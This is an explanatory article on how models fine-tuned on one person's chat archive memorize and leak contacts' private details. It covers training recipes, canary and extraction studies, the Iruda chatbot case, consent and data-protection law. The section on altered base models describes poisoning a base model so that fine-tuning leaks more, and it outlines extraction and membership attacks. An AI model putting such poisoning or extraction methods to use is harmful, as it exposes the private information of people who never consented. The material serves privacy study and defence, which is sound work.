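# Leakage of incidental private content from models fine-tuned on one person's data

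## How a model is fine-tuned on one person's messages, and how it can give them away

A personal language model is a general model that someone has trained further on one person's messages, notes or recordings, usually so that it writes the way that person does. People build such models as assistants, as stand-ins that answer friends on a messaging app, or for fun. The training material, including what other people wrote or said in it, is called a *personal archive*. The *owner* is the person whose archive it is and whom the model should serve or imitate. A *contact* is anyone else whose words or private facts appear in the archive. Most archives contain a lot of *incidental private content*, which the model does not need for its job, such as a friend's diagnosis or a colleague's salary. The model can learn this content in training and repeat it to anyone who uses it.

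In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison's *Replacing my best friends with an LLM* described how Izzy Miller had trained Meta's LLaMA model to simulate a group chat with five college friends, using seven years of their messages, about 500,000 in all. Miller had to extract the messages from a database on a Mac, build a training set from them and train the model with research code from Stanford. Packaged software now does all of this in a few commands.

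### From a chat log to training examples

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, the *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 4.6 if that probability was 1%, 0.7 if it was 50%, and zero if it was 100%. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this with the next batch of text. This procedure doesn't distinguish what the owner wants the model to learn from everything else in the messages. Learning the four digits of somebody's door code lowers the loss, just as learning the owner's habit of skipping capital letters does.

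*Fine-tuning* repeats this procedure on an existing model, the *base model*, with a small and specific dataset. People who fine-tune on their own messages rarely update all the weights. They usually use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights, the *LoRA adapter*. A model's weights are stored in large tables, and LoRA adds to a table the product of two much thinner ones. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds nearly 16.8 million numbers, the thin tables are 4,096 by *r* and *r* by 4,096, where *r* is the adapter's rank. At rank 8, the thin tables hold 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4 percent as many as the original table.

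A small adapter can still have room to store details from the messages. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), a rank-8 adapter on a Llama model with about a billion weights had 5.6 million weights. By comparison, ten years of one volunteer's messages, in a case described below, come to about 1.2 million tokens.

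How does a chat log become something a model can train on? Take an invented case. A friend of the owner, Ruben, writes that he can't come on Saturday because the hospital has moved his biopsy forward, and the owner offers him a lift. The training example uses the conversation up to and including Ruben's message as the *input* and the owner's offer as the *target*. In the usual setup the loss counts the target only:

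L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the target. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, explains that the input is left out of the loss because a chat model should learn to respond, and computing loss on prompts can make it memorize them. The input still affects every weight update, because the model conditions on it when predicting the target.

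Ruben's biopsy therefore enters training as background, which partly protects him. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails and planted *canaries* among the examples, which are invented secrets used to test whether a model reproduces them. Each canary was a four-digit code that the model had to produce in the target. When the input also showed the code, the model learned to copy it and could barely recall it later without the input, even after many repetitions. But a few repetitions could be enough for the model to memorize the code if the input hid it and the model had to produce it unaided.

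The emails were synthetic, but the same logic applies to chats, where something a contact confides is most likely to leak if the owner repeats it in another conversation. If Ruben texts his mother's door code and the owner repeats it in the next message, the model can lower the loss by copying the code from the context. If the owner instead gives the code to a plumber three weeks later, in a conversation where nobody has yet mentioned it, the model can lower the loss only by memorizing the code.

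A model may also leak details that appear in its training inputs but never in the targets, though the evidence is thin. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned a model on German hospital discharge summaries in which patients' and doctors' names appeared in the inputs but were masked in the targets. They tested it by giving it the fifty tokens before a name and the name's first letter. It completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and an average of 46 afterwards over five training runs, with wide variation between runs. The number of distinct names it completed barely changed, from 15 before to 14 after.

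A model like Miller's, which plays every member of a group, doesn't offer the friends even this partial protection, because it is trained to predict their messages too.

### Three recipes

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested whether a cheap model could pass for someone among people who knew them. They took twelve people's message histories, split them into conversations at gaps of more than six hours, and filtered out spam-like and lopsided exchanges. Each training example paired a conversation up to some point with the person's actual reply. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 500 examples per person, on about 4,000, or on everything available up to a cap, which came to 13,000 examples on average. The computing cost less than five dollars.

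In the test, 114 acquaintances held three-minute chats and guessed whether they were talking to a human or an AI. They judged the best version, which combined the full-data adapter with a searchable store of memories, to be human in 44 percent of conversations, compared with 71 percent for the real people. The best model that used a prompt and the same kind of store, without fine-tuning, reached 25 percent, and fine-tuning on 500 examples was enough to match it.

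An average example in the full set had 572 input tokens and 20 target tokens, so the loss covered about one token in thirty. The rest was context, much of it other people's messages. A contact's message can appear in the input for every reply the owner sends later in that conversation.

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. After anonymization, the data contained 12,151 conversations, 72,652 messages and 1,157,842 training tokens. They merged messages that one person sent within two minutes of each other, paired a message with its reply if the reply came within five minutes, and removed empty acknowledgments. They trained a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-7B for two passes through the data. Seven acquaintances ranked the volunteer's real answers above the models' imitations, while five strangers often preferred the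 imitations.

| | Base model | Data per person | Tokens | LoRA rank | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, small | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | about 500 examples | 0.3 million | 8 | 5 |
| Shi and colleagues, medium | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | about 4,000 examples | 2.4 million | 8 | 4 |
| Shi and colleagues, full | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | about 13,000 examples | 8.3 million | 8 | 3 |
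| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 12,151 conversations | 1.16 million | 4 | 2 |

The token totals aren't directly comparable because Shi and colleagues' totals include the long inputs, in which the same messages can recur across examples. Both teams had reasons beyond cost for choosing LoRA. Guo and colleagues found that full fine-tuning made their model substantially worse, and Shi and colleagues saw fewer random changes of subject with a LoRA adapter.

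Outside research, the best-known tool is WeClone, open-source software that turns a person's chat history into a chatbot. It had 18,400 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, at the start of December 2026, according to Trendshift's page tracking the repository, *xming521/WeClone* (2026). The user exports chats from Telegram, one folder per contact, and enters their own user ID to mark which lines are theirs. According to WeClone's *Data Preprocessing* page, a privacy filter then removes items such as phone numbers, and a script merges consecutive messages and matches questions to answers by time window. This step resembles Guo and colleagues' method. Training uses LoRA on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct by default and needs about 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, or 6 with the weights compressed to four bits, so it can run on a gaming computer. The user can then connect the result to a bot on Telegram,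 Discord or Slack, where the same contacts may talk to it.

### Memorized, detected, extracted

People say a model "leaked" something to describe quite different events, and the differences affect what a test can show. Suppose Ruben has texted the owner his mother's door code, 4471, so the owner can water her plants.

*Memorization* happens when the model gives a training detail more probability than it would have without that record. Before fine-tuning, say, the model spreads its guesses evenly and gives 4471 one chance in 10,000. Afterwards it gives 4471 one chance in fifty. It has memorized the code, even if nobody ever asks for it. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, argue that most published memorization scores come down to this comparison. In their general form, the score of a detail is the average over its tokens of

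log p(token | text before it) − log q(token | text before it),

where p is the fine-tuned model's probability and q that of some reference. The choice of reference decides what counts. Against random guessing, plain competence in English would look like memorization. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prefer a model trained the same way on the other half of the data, so that whatever both halves teach cancels out and only what is specific to particular records remains.

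*Membership inference* means telling from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Suppose Ruben's employer has a screenshot of a message in which Ruben calls his manager a fraud, and Ruben says the screenshot is a forgery. The employer gets access to the owner's model and finds that it gives the exact wording far more probability than similar sentences. That is good evidence that the message was in the archive and is genuine, which can get Ruben into trouble even though the employer already had the text. Any memorization score can be used as a membership test by setting a threshold. A common summary of how well the score works, the AUC, is the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random outside one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

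*Extraction* means getting the model to output a private training detail. For example, somebody types "The code to Ruben's mother's door is" and the model supplies 4471. With the numbers above, this might well fail at first. If the model gives 1234 a probability of one in thirty and always returns its most probable answer, it will return 1234. But if the model draws its answers at random in proportion to their probability, somebody who asks two hundred times can expect to see 4471 about four times. Schwarzschild and colleagues measure how highly the model ranks a secret with a score known as *exposure*, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates minus the base-2 logarithm of the secret's rank among them. A code that ranks second among 10,000 scores 12.3 out of a possible 13.3, even though the model's most probable answer is wrong.

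Formal definitions of extraction are stricter than the everyday idea. Szep and colleagues call a detail extractable if it is the model's most probable continuation of its length, given the true words that came before it. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) uses a test common in memorization research, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. That test would miss a model that told a stranger about Ruben's biopsy in different words. A failed extraction attempt also doesn't show that a detail is gone. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points to audits that recovered information from models after direct questions had mostly stopped working.

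### Facts that nobody wrote down

A model can also reveal a true fact that no message in the archive states. Ruben never tells the owner that he has stopped drinking, but he writes that he's busy every Thursday evening and that he'll have a soda water, and one morning he writes only "ninety days". When somebody asks the model why Ruben left the pub quiz team, it answers that he's in recovery. If the owner searched the archive for "alcohol", they would find nothing to delete.

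Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested when models memorize an answer and when they derive it. They trained models on invented job applicants' files to give each applicant's portal number, which followed from six details in the file by a rule the text never stated. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few passes and memorized almost nothing. When it was too hard to find, the models memorized which number went with each applicant's name and ID instead. Invented portal numbers are quite different from a friend's sobriety, but the result shows that a model can give a right answer without having memorized it. A long message history also gives a model more to infer from than a single file does. Guo and colleagues assume a model can infer the owner's opinions and preferences from years of context, and nothing restricts such inference to the owner.

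A model can also guess private details correctly, which is easy to mistake for extraction. Szep and colleagues' base model had never seen the private hospital records, yet it got those 25 names right. When one of their prompts told the model it was doing data recovery, the fine-tuned model produced 46,186 names that occurred somewhere in the records, and the base model produced 45,637. Szep and colleagues interpret the high counts as a sign that simpler prompts underestimate memorization, but the base model's similar count suggests that the prompt mostly draws out common names.

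Personal models also generate false details. One of Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which had no memory store, produced a story for an acquaintance about buying a 4K camera and selling it for lack of time. The acquaintance was fairly sure they were talking to the real person, despite not remembering that person having any interest in photography. A model could also generate a false story about a contact such as Ruben, in the owner's voice, for people who have good reason to believe it.

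### Why one person's archive is different

Most research on memorization uses large datasets pooled from many people. Borkar and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned on a million passages at a time, with a single pass over the data. A personal archive yields a few hundred to some thousands of examples, and the recipes above go over them two to five times. Both differences suggest more memorization. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models memorize more when the training set is smaller, and that memorization keeps growing long after the model has stopped improving on text it hasn't seen.

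Memorization also depends on the kind of text. In Borkar and colleagues' runs with a 1.4-billion-weight model, fine-tuning led to word-for-word memorization of 4.6 percent of email passages and 4.1 percent of chatbot conversations, compared with 0.015 percent of ordinary web text. They attribute the email and chat figures largely to duplicated and templated passages. Ruben's biopsy, which came up once in one phrasing, is therefore probably at less risk of leaking than a contact's divorce that the owner discussed with six people for a year.

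This repetition also distorts the measurements. The half-and-half comparison works because each record's sensitive details appear in only one half. If a personal archive is split at random, the divorce appears in both halves, the two models learn it equally well, and the score counts it as general knowledge, though it is general only within that archive. To measure what the model has learned about one contact, a tester would need a reference model trained on nothing about that contact.

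Finally, most people in the archive haven't agreed to its use in fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues left out the messages of anyone who had not consented. WeClone's disclaimer makes users responsible for obtaining appropriate authorization from the people in the data. Even an owner who asks every correspondent will miss people who are only mentioned, such as Ruben's mother, who never sent the owner a message but whose door code is in the archive. Szep and colleagues make a similar distinction between who contributed data and who it is about when they discuss differential privacy, which limits how much one unit of data can change a trained model.

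## Deciding whose information to protect, and from whom

Maya, an invented owner, wants a model that drafts replies in her style and answers friends on Telegram when she's busy. Her archive holds 12,000 conversations with 40 contacts, about as many conversations as Guo and colleagues' volunteer had. Her sister's phone number appears in 10 of them because people keep asking Maya for it. One of the contacts is Ruben, the friend whose hospital moved his biopsy. His diagnosis comes up in 3 conversations, in different words each time. He tells Maya that the lump was lymphoma, he jokes weeks later about being bald by spring, and Maya writes to her sister that Ruben has cancer. The code to his mother's front door appears in 1 conversation, in which Ruben sent it so Maya could water the plants.

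Before training the model, Maya has to decide whose details a leak would harm and who might get hold of them, because each protection helps only some people and guards against only some others. A filter that deletes phone numbers helps her sister but does nothing for Ruben. Training on her own computer keeps the archive from a cloud company but doesn't stop a curious colleague from questioning the finished bot. The table pairs the people at risk with those who could learn something about them.

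| Who could learn something | About Maya, the owner | About her sister and Ruben, who are contacts | About Ruben's mother, whom others only mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Things she wrote and forgot | Conclusions she never drew, such as why Ruben left the quiz team | Nothing much, since she has the code |
| A contact chatting with the model | What she told others about that contact | Ruben's diagnosis | The door code |
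| The public | Her opinions and habits | The sister's number, Ruben's diagnosis | The door code, useful only with an address |
| A holder of the adapter file | All that the model stores, with unlimited attempts | Whether a particular message from Ruben was in the archive | How the code ranks among all 10,000 |
| The hosting company | The whole archive, if it does the training | Every message they sent her | Everything anyone wrote about her |
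| The supplier of a tampered base model | What the finished model gives out, possibly more than it otherwise would | The same | The same |

### What each of them can see and do

Maya has the archive, so the model can reveal little to her that she couldn't look up. But other people's private information can still leak when she uses the model. If it drafts a reply to a colleague and mentions that Ruben is having chemo, she may send the reply without reading to the end.

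A contact who chats with the bot sees only its replies but knows what to ask. They may also have, on their own phone, some of the words that came before a secret. They already know most of what is in their own chat with Maya, so the harm comes when one contact learns what another wrote. This can happen without an attack, for example when Ruben's colleague asks the bot how Ruben is doing.

Strangers get the same replies if Maya connects the bot to an open Discord server or puts it on a website. They start without names or background, but there are more of them, they can run scripts that ask thousands of questions, and they have no friendship to lose. Maya can still limit the number of questions, read the logs and switch the bot off.

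She loses that control once somebody else has the adapter file. That person can combine it with the base model, which anyone can download, and run the result without question limits or output filters. They can also read the probabilities the model assigns to possible replies, so they can compare how the fine-tuned and base models score all 10,000 possible door codes without waiting for the model to produce the right one.

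A hosting company's access to private data depends on the service Maya rents. If the company does the fine-tuning, she has to upload the archive, and limiting what the model memorizes doesn't protect anyone from the company's staff or an intruder in its systems. If the company only runs the finished model, it holds the adapter and can read what contacts type to the bot. Maya can avoid the upload by training at home, which is realistic on the gaming computer that WeClone needs.

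One person can hold several of these positions. For example, a former partner who is among the 40 contacts and copies the adapter file has both background knowledge and unlimited attempts. Maya's choice of whom to protect also affects whether a differential privacy guarantee should count a single message or everything involving one contact as one unit.

### Base models altered to increase leakage

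Maya will probably download her base model from a public hub, where any registered user can upload one. An attacker could upload a model that works normally but memorizes more of the fine-tuning data than usual, then query Maya's fine-tuned model to extract that data.

*PreCurious* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker who controls the base model can influence how much a fine-tuned model memorizes, because memorization depends partly on where fine-tuning starts. The paper measured the effect with a strict membership test, which allows one false alarm per 10,000 records that weren't in the training data. On medical abstracts, the test identified 0.52 percent of the training records after fine-tuning from an ordinary base model and 68.33 percent after fine-tuning from an altered one. On the Enron emails, the nearest of the paper's datasets to a personal archive, the share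 rose from 0.30 to 2.40 percent, an eightfold increase that still left nearly all the emails undetected.

Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *Forget to Flourish*. They used machine unlearning, a technique for making models forget things, to prepare a base model that later overfits to private data. They limited the damage to the model's general ability so that a victim would have little reason to suspect it. The attack increased leakage in almost all their settings, including LoRA and a version of LoRA with the base model compressed to four bits, as someone might do on a home computer.

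How much of this applies to Maya depends on what the attacker knows and can see. Rashid and colleagues' extraction attack starts from the first fifth of each private text, and their membership attack needs the full text of the suspected records and the model's loss on them. A Telegram bot returns only text, not the loss. A stranger who uploads a model hoping that someone like Maya will download it doesn't have the openings of her messages, though her contacts have some of them. The stranger also gains nothing if only Maya can query the model.

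*MineGrad* by Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) considers a stronger attacker, a malicious server in federated learning. In this setup, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send a central server only the *gradients*, the numbers that indicate how to adjust the weights. The paper shows that the server can design the base model and the shared LoRA weights so that the gradients reveal the training text. If Maya trains on her own machine, she sends no gradients to anyone. She could be exposed if she used an app that trains on her phone and shares the updates, even though the messages themselves never leave the phone.

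Liu and colleagues advise downloading only verified, official models and watching for memorization even when ordinary quality checks look normal. They also warn against releasing a redacted copy of the training data. Given such a copy, their attack exposed a few secrets even after differentially private fine-tuning with a very strict epsilon of 0.05. Maya should therefore not publish a cleaned version of her archive alongside her model.

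### Scatter Lab and Iruda

A chatbot in South Korea exposed private messages to strangers in the winter of 2020 to 2021. Scatter Lab launched the chatbot, Iruda, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people used it within a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Scatter Lab had built it from conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular messaging app in the country. Choi explains in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection* that people had uploaded these chats to another of the company's services, Science of Love, to get dating advice. Each upload also contained a partner's words.

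Users soon reported private details in Iruda's replies, including real names and bank account numbers (Choi) and phone numbers and addresses (Kang, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*). Scatter Lab said it had de-identified all its training data, but the Personal Information Protection Commission, the Korean regulator, found that the company had trained on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses.

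Iruda pooled the chats of hundreds of thousands of people, while a model like Maya's learns from one person's archive. Iruda also chose each reply from a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, so a phone number in a reply could be a copy from that database. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much a fine-tuned model memorizes, but it does show what happens to the people concerned when strangers can question a system that holds private chats.

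The messages also got out through published files. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab had AI models on GitHub together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. These contained 22 first names and 34 locations, as well as people's gender and relationships. Press and legal accounts disagree on how precise the locations were. The Future of Privacy Forum says they left out districts and neighbourhoods, while Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, says they included them. During that time anyone could copy the files, and Scatter Lab had no way to recall the copies.

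In April 2021 the Commission imposed 103.3 million won in fines and penalties for eight violations, about 93,000 dollars or roughly 15 cents per user. The apps' terms had mentioned "New Service Development", but the Commission held that logging in under those terms was not consent, because users could not have foreseen from that phrase that their chats would be used to develop a chatbot. Jo also lists as violations processing information about people's sex lives without separate consent and failing to destroy the data of users who had left. The Commission's chairman said that even the experts had disagreed about the case.

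Some 300 users had meanwhile started a group lawsuit. Kang reports that they asked the court to preserve the databases as evidence because Scatter Lab planned to destroy the chatbot's database and model after the investigation. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs on 12 June 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that the company had not obtained clear, meaningful consent, and it rejected the defences that the data were sufficiently pseudonymized and that the training was scientific research. These defences are linked because Korean law permits the use of pseudonymized data without consent for scientific research, as Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) explains.

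The court awarded 100,000 to 400,000 won per person, or about 73 to 290 dollars (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). Scatter Lab appealed, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending, so the court's reasoning may not stand. The regulator has become stricter since 2021. In January 2025 it ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model trained on unlawfully obtained data, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*.

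### Information that moves to the wrong setting

The people who uploaded their chats to Science of Love had chosen to share them with a company, but they objected to where the chats went next. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, developed a theory in 2004 that explains why such a complaint can be justified. Under *contextual integrity*, people share information in a particular setting, under norms they mostly take for granted, and a later flow violates privacy if it breaks those norms, whether or not the information is secret. A description of a flow specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient.

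Ruben is the sender of the door code, Maya is the recipient, and his mother is the person concerned. The condition is that Maya uses the code to water the plants. If the bot gives the code to one of Maya's colleagues, the type of information and the person concerned are the same, but the recipient has changed and the condition no longer applies. Similarly, Maya's sister expects her to give the phone number to a cousin who asks, but doesn't expect a bot to post it on Discord. Maya therefore can't sort the archive into private and harmless items once and for all, because the same item can be fine to share with one recipient and harmful to share with another.

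This is awkward for fine-tuning because an adapter's weights are the same whoever is asking. Maya can state in the bot's prompt who is on the other end, but then she relies on the model to apply unwritten norms to details it may have memorized without the conversation they came from. If she keeps a detail out of the weights, she doesn't have to rely on the model to withhold it.

The theory helps less where people have no settled norms, and few people have any about chatbots trained on their friends' data. Nissenbaum presumes that existing norms should be kept, but allows that a new flow of information may be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better. Ruben might be tired of repeating his news and glad for the bot to pass it on to his and Maya's mutual friends, but she can't tell without asking him.

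### Whether contacts must agree

In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search, summarize and send texts in Apple's Messages app on a Mac. The plugin reads messages when the user asks it to and doesn't fine-tune a model on them, but the dispute that followed also applies to personal models. Sataua (2026) points out in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that the person who installs the plugin must approve the access, but the other people in the conversations don't have to.

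The security expert Paul Walsh compared the plugin to spyware and objected that the people he writes to would never learn that a third party could read the chat. He considers this different from a screenshot, which is one person's breach of trust, because the plugin gives an outsider ongoing access to the conversation. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought "spyware" was a little too strong, because the user has to switch the feature on, but he saw significant risk in giving a third party access to a channel that people regard as secure. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* adds that people often can't know whether someone in a chat has let a company's chatbot in. OpenAI says the plugin runs locally by default, reads messages only on request, and doesn't automatically upload or index the message history.

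OpenAI and the critics mostly disagree about who should decide how a person's messages are used. Someone who receives a letter may reread it, take notes on it or ask a friend what it means, and OpenAI's safeguards treat the messages on a Mac much like that letter, as something the user controls. The critics think that years of searchable conversation with forty people are no longer the user's alone to control.

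Fine-tuning weakens OpenAI's kind of defence. When Maya uses the plugin to find Ruben's message about the lump, the answer goes to her, the person he wrote to. If she trains a model on the message and lets others chat with it, the answer may go to anyone. Unlike a search, the model also keeps whatever it memorized after the request is over. But the plugin retrieves messages exactly, while an adapter memorizes only some of them, so fine-tuning isn't worse for her contacts in every respect. If Maya trained the model on her own computer and only she can use it, her contacts have a weak case against her.

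Asking forty people for consent is feasible, but if Ruben refuses and Maya removes everything he sent, as Shi and colleagues' rule would require, her own message to her sister still contains his diagnosis. One argument against giving every contact a veto is that Maya's messages to them are her own writing and a large part of her life. A workable compromise is to ask those who wrote a lot, honour refusals by searching for mentions of the person as well as messages they sent, and treat people who are only mentioned as having refused.

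### What data protection law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Keeping an archive of messages is such an activity, and fine-tuning a model at home for one's own use seems to be one too, although the GDPR doesn't mention models. The exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the tools, so a service that trained Maya's model for her would still have duties under the GDPR.

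An individual who publishes personal data loses the exemption. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer whose web page about her fellow parish workers mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons. The Court held that the exemption in the older directive, whose wording the GDPR kept, covers private and family life but not the publication of data to an indefinite number of people. It also held that the foot injury was health data, which gets extra protection. Much like Ruben's diagnosis, the injury was an incidental detail published without any intent to harm.

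On that reasoning, uploading the adapter to a public hub would make Maya a *controller*, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. She would need a legal basis for the processing, would usually have to inform the people concerned, and would normally need Ruben's explicit consent to process his diagnosis. Sharing a bot with only her forty contacts is closer to sharing within a private social circle than to publishing a web page, but each contact who uses it may receive the others' data, so she shouldn't count on the exemption.

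Maya can't assume that an adapter contains nobody's data just because it is a table of numbers. According to Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone using reasonably likely means could extract their data from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The GDPR doesn't apply to a model that is anonymous in this sense, although it did apply to the training.

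The Opinion also covers models built to reproduce an individual, such as one fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to mimic their voice. Such a model can't be anonymous. By the same logic, Maya's imitation of herself contains her own personal data, which she is free to share. Whether it also contains Ruben's data depends on evidence from attacks. The Board expects more thorough testing of a model that anyone can use than of one with a few known users.

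Paraphrase might not help her either, at least in South Korea. Chambers describes a 2025 Supreme Court case about a daycare director who watched security footage and told others that teachers had been using their phones at work. The Court held that passing on what the footage showed was a use of personal information beyond its original purpose, even though the director hadn't shared the footage itself. A model that described Ruben's illness in its own words would raise the same question.

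## Which private details a model stores, and training settings that reduce it

Maya's three secrets don't enter training equally often. Suppose she fine-tunes in the usual way, so that the loss counts only her own replies. She has typed her sister's number in ten replies to people who asked for it. She has mentioned Ruben's diagnosis in one reply, the message to her sister. Ruben mentioned it twice himself, but his messages serve only as input. She has never typed the door code, which Ruben sent her. If the training program goes over the archive three times, it adjusts the weights toward the number thirty times, toward the diagnosis three times and never directly toward the code.

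### How many repetitions it takes

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted secrets in a training set at different frequencies and counted how many the model reproduced. The set had 75,000 ordinary examples: 20,000 news items to sort by topic, 20,000 sentence pairs to check for logical agreement, and 35,000 passages from which the model had to list the personal details. They added 800 canaries, each an email address or phone number with the text leading up to it. The model received the leading text as input and was trained to produce the address or number. Of the canaries, 200 appeared once, 150 twice, 150 five times, 120 ten times, 100 twenty times and 80 fifty times, for a total of 8,450 added examples.

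They trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on each of four models with 1 to 2 billion weights, in three passes over the training data. The *learning rate*, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was a low 0.00001. They then gave each model the leading text of every canary and counted the canary as extracted if the address or number appeared in the model's most probable reply. The table shows the percentage of canaries extracted for each number of copies in the training data, averaged over three training runs.

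| Model | Gradient clipping | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | no | 0 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 38.7 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | no | 0.8 | 9.1 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | yes | 0 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 40.8 | 93.0 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 83.3 |
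| VaultGemma-1B | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 45.8 |
| VaultGemma-1B | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 45.0 |

Each column covers a different group of canaries, so the groups with more copies might by chance have contained easier secrets. Noor and colleagues checked this by training Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 canaries at every frequency except two copies. Extraction rose from 0 percent at one copy to 36 percent at five, 90 percent at ten and 98 percent at fifty. Sampling ten replies per canary instead of taking the most probable one hardly changed the results.

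The differences between base models in the table mostly disappeared when Noor and colleagues trained every model with the settings that gave the best validation scores on the three tasks. The table comes from one cautious set of training settings, under which ten copies were enough to extract 88 percent of the canaries from Gemma-2 and none from VaultGemma, whose developers had used differential privacy in its original training. With the best-scoring settings, extraction at ten copies reached 69 percent for LLaMA and between 94 and 96 percent for the other three models, including VaultGemma. For Gemma-3, 30 percent of the canaries that appeared once could be extracted, although this figure varied widely between runs. These settings also raised Gemma-3's accuracy from 90 to 92 percent on the news items and from 75 to 81 percent on the sentence pairs. Anyone who tunes a personal model for the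 best performance should therefore expect results closer to these than to the table.

*Gradient clipping* limits how strongly a single example can change the weights. The training program computes each example's gradient separately and, if its length exceeds a maximum, shrinks it to that maximum. A surprising phone number normally produces a large gradient, so clipping weakens it more than it weakens an ordinary sentence. At ten copies clipping cut extraction from 64 to 2 percent for LLaMA and from 88 to 41 percent for Gemma-2, with almost no loss of accuracy. It can't do much about repetition, because fifty copies get fifty small pushes, and at that count it made Gemma-3 leak more. (Adding random noise to the clipped gradients, as DP-SGD does, brought extraction to zero at every count, at a considerable cost in accuracy.)

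The ten-copy column is the nearest match for Maya's sister's number, but only a loose one, because Noor and colleagues used identical copies, while Maya's ten replies follow ten differently worded questions. The variety probably slows memorization somewhat, since the number isn't tied to one lead-in, but it probably also makes the number easier to extract with a new question. The attack assumed that the attacker had the exact leading text. This is hardly an obstacle for the sister's number, because a contact who types "what's your sister's number?" is already close to the training text. An attacker would have to know much more to extract a secret that came up once in a long conversation.

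### Measuring what one record adds

The better-tuned Gemma-3 stored secrets it had seen in only one example, which repetition doesn't explain. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied which training choices lead to this, using the half-and-half comparison from the first section. Their score, the *target reference advantage* (TRA), is a token's log-probability under the model trained on the record (the *target*) minus its log-probability under the model trained on the other half of the data (the *reference*).

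Suppose Maya had typed the door code 4471 to a plumber, and that each digit is one token. The model trained on that conversation has partly learned the code. The reference model was not trained on it, so it gives each of the ten digits equal probability.

| | 4 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| TRA | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.61 | 2.08 |

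The score of the whole code is the average, 1.32. Multiplying the probabilities gives the target model a 1 in 50 chance of producing the whole code and the reference model a 1 in 10,000 chance. A phrase Maya uses constantly, such as "no worries", scores only 0.07 if the target model gives it a probability of 0.30 and the reference model 0.28. Both models learned it because it appears in both halves of the archive. Comparing the target model with its base model instead would count all of Maya's habits as memorization.

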